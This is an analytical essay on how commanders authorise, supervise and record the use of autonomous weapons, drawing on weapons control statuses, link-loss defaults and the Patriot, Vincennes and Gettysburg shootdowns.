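Even under Hold, the self-defence exception lets the software fire on a friendly aircraft that it mistakes for a missile diving on the battery. Commanders who want a person to approve every shot have to order that separately.

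### Extending the statuses to other autonomous weapons

*Machines Under Command*, a 2026 opinion article in The American Mind, proposes that all American autonomous weapons operate under these statuses. The responsible commander would set the status based on how hard it is to distinguish lawful targets in the area, and could choose the most permissive statuses only where this is easy. For example, the commander could choose free or tight for ships in the Taiwan Strait but would have to choose hold in downtown Tehran.

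The proposal has several merits. Officers already know the vocabulary, and a status is, in the article's words, "a decision with a name and an owner". The proposal also fits the American position that the right amount of human judgment depends on the circumstances.

But a status governs only how sure the unit must be of a target's identity, not the type of target, the search area, the time or the number of attacks. A missile battery needs few other limits because it stays in one place and shoots at things in the air, where transponders and flight corridors help to sort friend from foe. A drone searching a province has none of these advantages. When The American Mind describes the Taiwan Strait as an easy case, it assumes a declared conflict zone, little civilian traffic and a weapon that attacks only warships. Those assumptions provide most of the safety. In peacetime the strait is one of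 the world's busiest shipping routes, and a weapon under "free" without a narrow target profile could attack any merchant ship still there.

The article is also inconsistent about "hold". It first defines the status as allowing self-defence, then says that under hold in Tehran a person would have to authorise each engagement. But a drone that may defend itself or nearby troops without a person's authorisation could still open fire in a crowded street.

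Another difficulty is that a status permits firing but does not order it. A crew under "free" might hold fire on an unknown aircraft because it is slow and has just taken off from a civilian airport. In automatic mode, software fires at everything the status permits unless someone has programmed further conditions. The American Mind argues that people who trust commanders to set these statuses for soldiers should trust them to do so for machines. The comparison leaves out the soldiers' restraint, which limits the damage when a commander picks the wrong status.

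The weapons control statuses would still be worth using as one line in a larger order. That order would need to define "positively identified" numerically, because a machine that rates an object 90% likely to be hostile cannot apply "tight" until someone has set the threshold. A commander can change the status only while there is a radio link. A munition without one keeps the status it had at launch, so the order should make that status expire.

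### Deveraux's framework for different levels of command

Deveraux also complains that American policy gives developers plenty of guidance but commanders very little. The short directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, and Deveraux finds that the word never makes clear what a commander must do before using an autonomous weapon. Deveraux proposes a remedy with four parts: certification of planners and operators, authority to release the weapon, restrictions on its use, and accountability afterwards.

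Certification would resemble the Army's course for joint fires observers, with classroom teaching and simulated missions. Once a certified staff had planned a lawful engagement, that planning would satisfy the requirement for appropriate human judgment, and no further human judgment would be needed after the weapon was activated.

Deveraux warns against keeping every release decision with the defence secretary or a combatant commander, because a tactical weapon would then be available too rarely to be useful. A joint task force or a division (10,000 or more soldiers) could hold authority over the most controversial systems, which operate deep in enemy territory. Authority over less controversial ones could pass down to a brigade of a few thousand, or even a battalion of several hundred. The level would vary by theatre and weapon, as it does for long-range Army missiles and scatterable mines.

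The mines are the better model because, like autonomous weapons, they wait for a target that nobody has seen. The Army has traditionally given authority over longer-lasting mines to more senior commanders. The same principle would suit autonomous weapons. A battalion commander can probably judge what will happen on a nearby road in the next 20 minutes, but not over the next three days.

Most restrictions would come from a checklist used in planning. Staff would have to specify flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may go without human contact. They would also have to adjust the permitted targets to each phase of the operation and give the tactical reason for using an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications, a lack of air support or a unit in extreme danger.

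Deveraux tries the framework on imaginary missions. In one, a swarm of small drones protects troops by flying into enemy drones. The mission commander's order sets when the operator may activate the swarm, and the operator supervises it on a tablet. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander may let the operator stop supervising and fight. This division of authority is sensible because it gives a named person the decision to end supervision and makes staff plan for it.

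In another mission, loitering munitions cover an enemy supply road and may attack if they detect three or more vehicles, or a fuel truck. A column of refugees or an aid convoy would meet the first condition. The weapons would have permission to attack these civilians even if certified staff planned the mission, the right commander authorised it and the order recorded every restriction, as the checklist requires. The framework is a good way to assign decisions to levels of command, but it needs an additional test of whether the people at each level know enough about the area to make them.

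### The comparison with mission command

Officers sometimes defend such delegation by comparing it with mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and lets them choose the method. Cherry and Johnson draw on this idea when they compare a machine's limits with a Marine platoon's orders. They quote the American military dictionary's definition of commander's intent, which is supposed to let subordinates achieve the desired result without further orders "even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

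Part of this also applies to autonomous weapons. Like a platoon, a weapon can work within set limits and keep operating when the radio fails. In both cases, the commander needs grounds for confidence beforehand, which come from training and experience with the platoon and from test results with the weapon.

A commander's intent transfers poorly to autonomous weapons. A platoon sent to destroy a bridge before enemy tanks can cross would hold off if it found no tanks and saw its own side's ambulances using the bridge, but a munition given the bridge's coordinates would still hit it. British doctrine from 2018, which Cherry and Johnson quote, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". A munition that matches radar signals against a library clearly can't do that.

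This gap may narrow, because current AI models can read an order, identify its purpose and notice when the facts no longer fit the order. A commander would still need evidence that a particular weapon does this reliably while an enemy is trying to deceive it. Until that evidence exists, it is safer to write orders for the weapon as if it could not understand their purpose, and to list each foreseeable change as an explicit condition for stopping.

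Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Engineers can give an autonomous weapon a safeguard that resembles refusal, such as a list of hospitals it will not strike, but this blocks only the orders its designers foresaw, and only until someone with access changes the list. Replacing soldiers with machines also leaves fewer people who might object. Those who remain, such as the planner, the legal adviser and the operator, therefore need explicit authority to stop an activation, and enough information and time to use it.

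The prospect of a court martial encourages a lieutenant to take care but has no effect on a weapon. Responsibility for what the weapon does stays with people, though lawyers disagree about which people are liable. The commander also loses the protection of having subordinates who judge orders differently. Ten platoon leaders given the same bad order will probably interpret it in several ways, and some will question it, while ten munitions with the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

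Autonomous weapons consequently call for more detailed orders than mission command does, even when they act with less supervision than any platoon.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the 12th combatant command. The published plans are mainly about supplying autonomous weapons rather than directing them in battle. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the aim is to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology.

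Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth promised to give the command "service-like authorities" and to merge procurement with operations. Operators would work directly with companies to adapt equipment quickly, and spending decisions would move closer to front-line units. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that the services would create new specialist careers and that each would set up a component command.

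The approved mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to a Pentagon memo of 30 November, is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, and the team preparing it was to consult Congress about the proposed powers by the end of December. The memo says that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

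On this evidence, the command would decide what to buy, how to maintain and adapt it, and probably how to train people to use it. Neither the announcement nor the memo gives it authority over individual attacks. The regional combatant commander and the units below would presumably still decide on purpose, rules of engagement and weapons release. The Pentagon has not announced that the new command would take over the senior review of autonomous weapons.

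A combatant command of this kind would still complicate the two lines of authority, because it would do much of a service's work. US Special Operations Command already combines these roles, so the combination can work. It buys its own specialised equipment and prepares forces that normally fight under regional commanders. Autonomous weapons add a further problem, because changing their software can change what they attack.

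If the new command's engineers improve a drone's target recognition and send the update to units in the Pacific overnight, the drone may start attacking a type of vehicle it used to ignore, although no one in the operational chain has changed an order. The update may also take the drone outside its approval, which would leave the regional commander in breach of the directive without knowing it. The legislation, or the defence secretary's delegation if Congress does not act, should therefore specify who may change a weapon's targeting software during an operation and require the regional commander's consent before a changed weapon flies.

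## Keeping a person able to supervise and stop the weapon

An order can give an operator the authority to stop an autonomous weapon, but the operator also needs enough time to act, enough information to see that something is wrong, a good idea of what the weapon will do next, and a control that works. Without all of these, the operator isn't really supervising the weapon. American crews operating highly automated air-defence systems have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, and the inquiries that followed are the best evidence from combat of how supervision fails.

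### What the interface has to provide

An operator and a weapon exchange information through an interface of screens, switches and software. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires this interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The 2012 edition had almost the same list but required "traceable" feedback instead. The change should help the operator while the weapon is in use, since a traceable record mainly helps an investigator afterwards.

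These requirements have gaps. An operator can learn from feedback on the system's status that a launcher is armed, but not what is in front of the missile's seeker. Deactivating a battery may prevent the next shot without recalling a missile already in the air. The interface rules set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. The directive's principles for AI add that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they can do so only after someone notices the behaviour.

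*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives a more useful test. An operator should be able to observe what the system is doing, predict what it will do, and direct it. For example, if a munition searches for radars and sends back live video, its operator can observe it. To predict its behaviour, the operator must also know such things as whether it will still attack a radar that has just switched off. If the munition has no abort command, the operator cannot prevent a mistake even when the video shows it happening.

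Puscas also uses a standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant objects, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. An air-defence operator might perceive a symbol on a screen, understand it as a missile diving on the battery, and project that it will hit in 40 seconds. If the object is a friendly aircraft, the operator has perceived the symbol correctly but misunderstood it, so the projection is wrong.

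A cleaner display may not prevent such mistakes. Several experts Puscas interviewed believe simple displays hide complexity without reducing it. One red symbol marked "hostile" does not show whether the identification came from a radio signal, the object's speed or a weak match with a library. But an operator with 30 seconds cannot read a page of explanation. A reasonable compromise is to show the basis for an identification on request and flag any disagreement between sensors automatically.

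### A time budget for one missile

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 25,000 ÷ 300, or about 83 seconds. If the system needs 20 seconds to track the missile and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it, about 33 seconds remain for a person to decide whether to fire. In general:

Time for a decision = detection range ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

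| Missile speed (metres per second) | Time to arrival (seconds) | Time for a decision (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83 | 33 |
| 400 | 63 | 13 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 |
| 900 | 28 | None; 22 seconds short |

The fastest missile arrives too soon for anyone to approve a shot after it appears, so the commander has to decide in advance by choosing an automatic mode and the criteria for firing. Automatic mode is not enough by itself, because tracking and interception take 50 seconds and the missile arrives in 28. The ship also needs to track the missile faster and hit it closer in, so that the interceptor's flight is shorter. If tracking took eight seconds and the flight took 15, about five seconds would remain, which is enough for software but too little for a person to do much more than press a button.

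Earlier detection would help more. A radar that detected the fast missile at 75 kilometres would give the crew the same 33 seconds they have against the slow one. Spotting a wave-skimming missile at that distance usually requires an aircraft or another ship, because the curve of the earth hides the missile from the ship's own radar.

The 33 seconds are also a generous estimate, because the crew have that long only if the interceptor hits the missile at the last possible moment and never misses. If they want time for a second interceptor, they lose another 30 seconds and have about three left. If the operator has to get approval by radio from a more senior officer, that conversation takes up some of the same time.

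The mode also determines what happens if the operator does nothing. If a distracted operator fails to respond in a mode that requires approval, the system doesn't fire and the missile may hit the ship. In an automatic mode, the system fires anyway, perhaps at a friendly aircraft. Automatic mode can leave more time for a veto if operators can abort an interceptor in flight, but they have to be looking for a reason to abort.

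### Several missiles at once

If four of the slower missiles appear together, one operator has about eight seconds for each, or about four seconds each if there are eight. An operator who needs ten seconds to decide properly can deal with three.

Even when the missiles arrive five seconds apart, the operator falls behind, because each new missile adds five seconds to the time available but takes ten seconds to judge. The operator finishes the fifth decision in time and the sixth about two seconds too late.

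A second operator roughly doubles the number of missiles that can be judged, provided the two do not spend time agreeing who will judge which ones. The commander could also let an operator approve all eight missiles as one group. This is sensible if they have the same speed, height and direction, but if the system has wrongly included a friendly aircraft in the group, that aircraft will be shot at too. The remaining option is an automatic mode. The commander should set it before the attack, limit it to the directions from which missiles may come, and keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of that airspace while the mode is on.

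### Patriot's two modes

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode that fires only if an operator authorises the engagement and an automatic mode that fires unless an operator halts it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

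Engineers adapted the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft and much more room for mistakes. Hawley calls its software "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, and operators had few chances to influence an engagement already under way.

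When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it therefore advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for a person to take part in each engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. In 1992, Hawley warned Army developers about relying on automatic mode, without effect.

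### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were assigned to defend against ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though crews could protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

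The first was a British Tornado, in March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew could not see the aircraft itself because the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The British board of inquiry reported that the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming towards them, got no friendly reply to an electronic identification signal, and fired in self-defence. The crew's own communications equipment was still in transit, so their only link to battalion headquarters was a poor one, by radio through a nearby battery.

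Accounts differ on whether the system was in automatic mode. Puscas says the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, which implies that it was, while the British board says the crew launched the missile. Either way, the people who could have prevented the shot had only the computer's classification and a missing reply to judge by.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented firing, but they left the engagement software in automatic mode. In April, a radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. Hawley reports that the tactical director, the officer coordinating several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."

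The tactical director meant only to get the launchers ready. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten.

The commanders had added a human decision without making it clear that it was a decision to fire. Switching a launcher to "ready" now meant firing it, but the order still sounded like preparation. The person giving the order was not at the battery, so a clear screen there would not have been enough. The battalion's display needed to show that "ready" now meant "fire", and the order needed a different name. Semi-automatic mode would have been safer where time allowed, because approval in that mode is plainly a decision to shoot.

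An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley's view is more convincing as a judgment of the officer, but the board identified a gap. If a crew can abort a missile in flight, someone should have the specific job of looking for reasons to do so.

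### What the Patriot inquiries found

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks but not the war the crews were in.

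Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the 30 days, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, or one for every 4,000 or more friendly flights. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by this much, even a very accurate system will make a worrying share of its attacks on friends. Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one error per 20,000 flights, but they were 18% of its 11 engagements. A manufacturer would probably quote the error rate per flight. The share of engagements matters more to an operator who has just seen a "hostile" symbol and has to decide how far to believe it.

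False tracks also appeared more than once. In the *60 Minutes* report *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, described crews seeing incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist or were really American aircraft. The programme counted three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses of Patriot. The Defense Science Board also counted three incidents, but its third was an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery.

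The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. The recommendation is sound, but a ballistic missile may leave no time for an operator to approve the shot. Keeping automatic mode for ballistic missiles and requiring approval for everything else would not be enough, because the software had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The system would also need an independent check, such as a track from a second radar, before it fired automatically.

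After the war, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, Vane was concerned about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and "unwarranted trust in automation". He described the crews' job to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had not accepted that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one.

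### USS *Vincennes*: people misread a working system

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that links its radar, computers and missiles. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes several Aegis modes, ranging from manual control to Auto-Special, in which the ship fires at whatever meets criteria its crew has set, unless someone stops it. The crew can also block all firing with a separate inhibit switch.

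On *Vincennes*, Aegis was in semi-automatic mode and could not launch until a person authorised it. Captain Will Rogers held that authority. He told the regional task force commander that he intended to fire, and the commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The crew broadcast warnings and got no answer.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by Iranian military aircraft, while *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But an operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because the equipment was still interrogating the area around the airport and picked up another aircraft. Others in the command centre reported that the airliner was descending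 towards the ship.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. Puscas instead blames an overly complex display and too much trust in Aegis. The criticism of the display has some merit, because the large screens did not show altitude and operators had to compare successive readings on a small one to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended giving crews the option of displaying altitude on the large screens. Excessive trust is a less convincing explanation, because the crew would have been right to believe the altitude data.

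By Crowe's account, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, more than six times the 33 seconds in the missile example. The extra time did not help because each new report seemed to confirm the last. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

The two cases call for different remedies. Patriot's software misclassified aircraft, and its crews had little information that could contradict it. On *Vincennes*, the correct data were available, but the crew gave the captain a wrong interpretation of them. Requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, because the ship already required it. Having one person independently check the raw altitude and identification data, with the authority to interrupt, might have helped.

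### What experiments show about supervisors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that warned them of events, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to warn of an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments were correct.

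In these results, people without an aid missed 3% of events, and people with one missed 41%. A safety calculation that used the 3% figure for an operator watching an automatic weapon could understate missed failures by a factor of nearly 14. A supervisor who catches 59% of failures is still much better than no supervisor.

Reliable machines can be especially hard to supervise. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people who monitored an automated system while also steering and managing fuel on a flight simulator. Participants detected about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied over time, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. People whose only task was monitoring did well in both conditions. This is a good reason not to give the person who supervises a weapon other jobs, such as driving a vehicle or answering the radio.

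Puscas reports that people cannot sustain constant attention while passively monitoring a system, and that they make more errors the longer they do it, even with careful selection and training. Puscas also describes an "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to be aware of critical information and ready to take over as the automation becomes more reliable. Short shifts help, as do tasks such as searching the display for anomalies. Prompts to check the system's status may also help, although operators can learn to dismiss them without looking.

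One person can also supervise only a limited number of weapons. Cummings and Guerlain tested this limit in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. The results suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

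Staff can use that threshold for a first estimate. If each munition needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, it takes 10% of an operator's time, so one operator could supervise about seven. This is an upper limit for quiet periods. If three of the seven find possible targets in the same minute, the operator faces the same problem as the ship's crew with several missiles. Twelve is not a safe number for other weapons, because the sailors in the experiment did not have to distinguish fighters from civilians.

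In the largest and most recent of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course may therefore be worse than none if it makes operators confident without showing them how the system fails.

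None of these experiments put anyone in danger or used a fielded autonomous weapon, and most of the participants were not soldiers, so the percentages will not transfer directly to a weapon crew. But the results agree with what happened to the Patriot crews, whose training encouraged them to trust a system that was usually right, and who had long periods with nothing to do.

Puscas recommends training that gives operators a mental model of the system, including where it is most vulnerable and how its behaviour changes with its surroundings. Crews should therefore practise with unexpected failures, such as false tracks and wrong identifications, as well as successful interceptions. It is harder to train operators on systems that keep learning, because the weapon they trained on may behave differently in the field. Freezing the software before deployment avoids that problem. Operators should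 be retrained after any later update that changes what the weapon attacks or how it warns them.

### When the link fails

A person supervising a distant weapon depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. In 2012, the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing the link.

The 2023 edition of the directive omits this rule, which makes a weapon harder to test. Under the old rule, a tester could cut the link, show the drone an unfamiliar tank and fail the design if it attacked. An attack in the same test today would be good evidence that someone had misclassified the drone, but no clause specifies what must happen when the link is lost.

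More general rules still apply. For example, a weapon must stop or get an operator's input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. The Department of Defense also counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. But the department adds that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets. A weapon approved to search on its own may therefore continue after losing its link, if the risk is acceptable.

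The wording is stricter for operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the system fails. Losing communications can be such a failure, so a weapon supervised only by radio arguably does not meet the definition if it keeps attacking without a link. It could then need senior review, because some defensive weapons are exempt only if an operator supervises them. In the letter about revising the directive, Gallego listed the ability to terminate engagements among the things the directive's procedures secure, so the wording on this in the next edition is worth checking.

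The directive leaves the exact behaviour to designers and commanders. The following defaults are consistent with its categories:

| Situation when the link fails | Suggested default |
|---|---|
| Operator has selected a target and the weapon is still tracking it | Finish the attack within a short time limit, then abort |
| Operator has selected a target but the weapon has lost it | Do not look for a substitute; leave or disarm |
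| Weapon is searching and its approval assumes supervision | Hold fire, try to regain the link, then return or disarm |
| Weapon has approval to search without supervision | Continue within the limits set before launch |
| Air-defence battery loses contact with headquarters | Crew on site keep control under orders issued in advance |

Just Security describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, which fit the first row, and the Russian V2U, which fits the fourth row if Ukrainian intelligence is right about it.

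Whether a weapon stops or continues when it loses its link, the enemy can exploit its response. If drones go home, a jammer is a cheap defence against them. If they start searching for targets on their own, the enemy can remove human supervision by jamming them, perhaps over a town. Interference from friendly equipment could also remove it by accident. A commander should therefore launch a supervised weapon where jamming is likely only if its behaviour without a link would also be acceptable there. A weapon that needs a person to make its use lawful should not have a mode that continues the mission without one when the signal drops.

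Links can also fail partially, so an operator may still receive video after commands stop reaching the weapon, and may not realise that the abort button no longer works. The weapon should regularly confirm that it can receive commands, and the operator's screen should show when the last confirmation arrived. The order needs to specify how long a gap in confirmations counts as a lost link, because a weapon that waits a minute before reacting is unsupervised for that minute.

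Even a working link has delays. Suppose the video arrives one second late, the operator takes two seconds to react, the abort command takes another second, and the weapon needs three seconds to turn away. The operator cannot abort in time for anything that first comes into the camera's view less than seven seconds before impact. A child who walks into the street five seconds before impact will appear on the operator's screen, but the operator will press the button too late. Testers should measure this interval for each weapon over the links it will use in combat, and report it to the commander who must decide whether the street is likely to stay empty.

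## Recording the arrangement in orders, settings and logs

When American forces use an autonomous weapon, the information about who decides what is spread across several records. The Pentagon approves a type of weapon, the military services write its manuals and train its operators, commanders issue orders for each operation, and crews enter settings into the machine. A reviewer has to combine these records and check that they agree. Outsiders can usually read only the most general ones.

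### The documents and who signs them

| Document | What it establishes | Who issues it | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior approval, or a record of why the weapon needs none | The uses the Pentagon has accepted | Three top officials for an approval; no named signatory for an exemption | Rarely public |
| Concept of employment | The missions the weapon is for, and what people do in them | The military service, or the Joint Staff for joint use | Restricted or classified |
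| Doctrine | General principles of planning and command | The services; the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for joint doctrine | Partly public |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | How a crew sets up and uses the weapon | The military service | Mostly restricted or classified |
| Weapon system safety rules | Precautions against serious accidents | A "competent authority" | Varies |
| Operator certification | That an operator has had the training | The military service | Internal |
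| Rules of engagement | When and within what limits forces may use force | The defence secretary, with additions by commanders | Usually classified |
| Operation order | The mission, units, area and times | The commander | Usually classified |

Suppose a munition searches for radars ahead of an air raid. Its concept of employment might have a person choose the search area. The tactics, techniques and procedures would set out how the crew enter the area's boundary into the system and check it, and the operation order would give that night's coordinates. A safety rule might require the launcher to stay switched off during loading, even if the order already allows the crew to fire.

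The operator needs a certificate, but the Department of Defense does not require one for the commander who approves the search. It only tells the services to review training periodically so that commanders understand the weapon's limitations. Deveraux's proposal to certify planners as well would partly fill that gap.

A weapon can be exempt from senior review if, for example, it is semi-autonomous, or if it defends a crewed ship against missiles under an operator's supervision. The directive says the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require someone to document that decision, and that this "should" happen before formal development and again before fielding. It does not specify who signs or what reasons they must give. Because the exemption depends on the intended use, the record needs to describe that use closely enough for a reviewer to notice a later departure from it. For example, "automatic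 fire at incoming missiles within ten miles of a crewed ship, with an operator at the console" would be adequate, but "ship defence" is too vague.

The rules of engagement for one operation may be spread across several documents. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for American military lawyers, states that the defence secretary can supplement the standing rules for one region, mission or operation, and that subordinate commanders add their own. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, instructions on self-defence, including whether it extends to defending others, normally appear in "special instructions". A planner who programs a weapon from the operation order alone could miss those instructions.

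The International Institute of Humanitarian Law publishes a handbook on rules of engagement, partly because classification often stops armed forces from sharing their experience of them. General doctrine is easier to find. For example, the British government hosts NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026). NATO members record any parts they do not accept on its national reservations page, so staff in a multinational headquarters should check that page before assuming that every ally follows the same text.

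### Command decisions stored as settings

Some command decisions exist only as settings in a machine. On American warships with the Aegis combat system, the crew can store rules called doctrine statements, which have little to do with published doctrine. Each one instructs the computer to respond in a certain way if a tracked object meets certain conditions. The real conditions are secret, but a simplified, invented example might read:

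> If an object is within 15 nautical miles, below 500 feet, faster than 400 knots, heading for the ship and giving no friendly reply, fire two missiles unless an operator stops the engagement.

Whoever approves this rule decides what the ship will attack, at what range and with how many missiles, perhaps days before any object appears. A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes the general function, in which people enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select" the system's automated reactions.

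Unclassified sources give little detail on who must approve an Aegis statement or order its activation. The captain is responsible for the ship and writes its battle orders, so the captain is the natural person to approve each statement and name those who may activate it. Slides from an undated course at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School give some idea of where to record this. Those on *Battle Orders* list the choice of equipment modes among the minimum contents. They also say captains should decide how much latitude to give the tactical action officer, who can fight the ship on the captain's behalf, in releasing weapons. Another slide, *Fighting Notebook*, recommends keeping the orders together with a summary of the rules of engagement and timelines for likely threats.

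The stored rule can depart from the written order in several ways, as the invented example shows.

| Written order | Stored rule | How they can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Engage missiles attacking the ship | Low, fast and heading for the ship | A friendly jet may fly the same way |
| Do not engage friendly aircraft | Do not fire if there is a friendly reply | A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken |
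| Use automatic fire only during the raid | Active until someone switches it off | The crew may forget after the raid |
| Protect the carrier as well | Heading for the ship | A missile heading for the carrier may not meet the condition |

The first three differences could cause an attack the captain did not want, and the last could prevent one the captain wanted. Someone other than the person who entered the rule should therefore compare it with the order line by line, then test it against simulated aircraft and missiles.

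Rules that can be active together need to be checked in combination as well as separately. If a crew can switch ten rules on or off independently, there are 1,024 (2^10) possible combinations, and testers will not have tried them all. When a system changes after its initial operational tests, the Department of Defense requires testing of new "operating states" to the extent that the department's test office directs. New settings and software updates can also take a weapon outside its approval. The sensible precaution is to give crews a short list of tested combinations and require a senior officer's consent for any other.

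Even when the order and the settings agree, the equipment may not supply the facts they depend on. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier, and narrowly missed another. The captain, not an automatic mode, decided to fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew on watch did not know the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was not working. The Navy later found related software problems on other ships. An automatic rule with "no friendly reply" as a condition would have depended on the same equipment. Battle orders should specify which rules the crew must switch off when a sensor fails, and someone has to tell the crew when one does.

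### Devitt's advance control directives

A doctrine statement is an order given in advance, but it does not record how carefully anyone considered it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a more deliberate procedure modelled on advance care directives, which patients sign to govern their treatment if they become unable to decide. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for situations in which no person could usefully decide at the time.

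Devitt, who worked at the Australian research centre Trusted Autonomous Systems, identifies three such situations: systems that act too fast for a person to follow, systems that act so slowly that nobody can stay attentive, and systems made up of many machines acting at once. Before signing, decision-makers would work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers would run the simulations at a speed that suits people, slowing down a defence that reacts in milliseconds so that commanders could consider each step, and speeding up a months-long underwater patrol. For a swarm, they would run many tests at high speed and show people the range of results.

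This planning is the most useful part of the proposal. A commander who has watched a munition respond to 50 simulated radars, some of them beside hospitals, knows much more about what the signature permits than one who has only read a data sheet. If staff keep the simulation results with the directive, a reviewer can also see which situations the commander considered.

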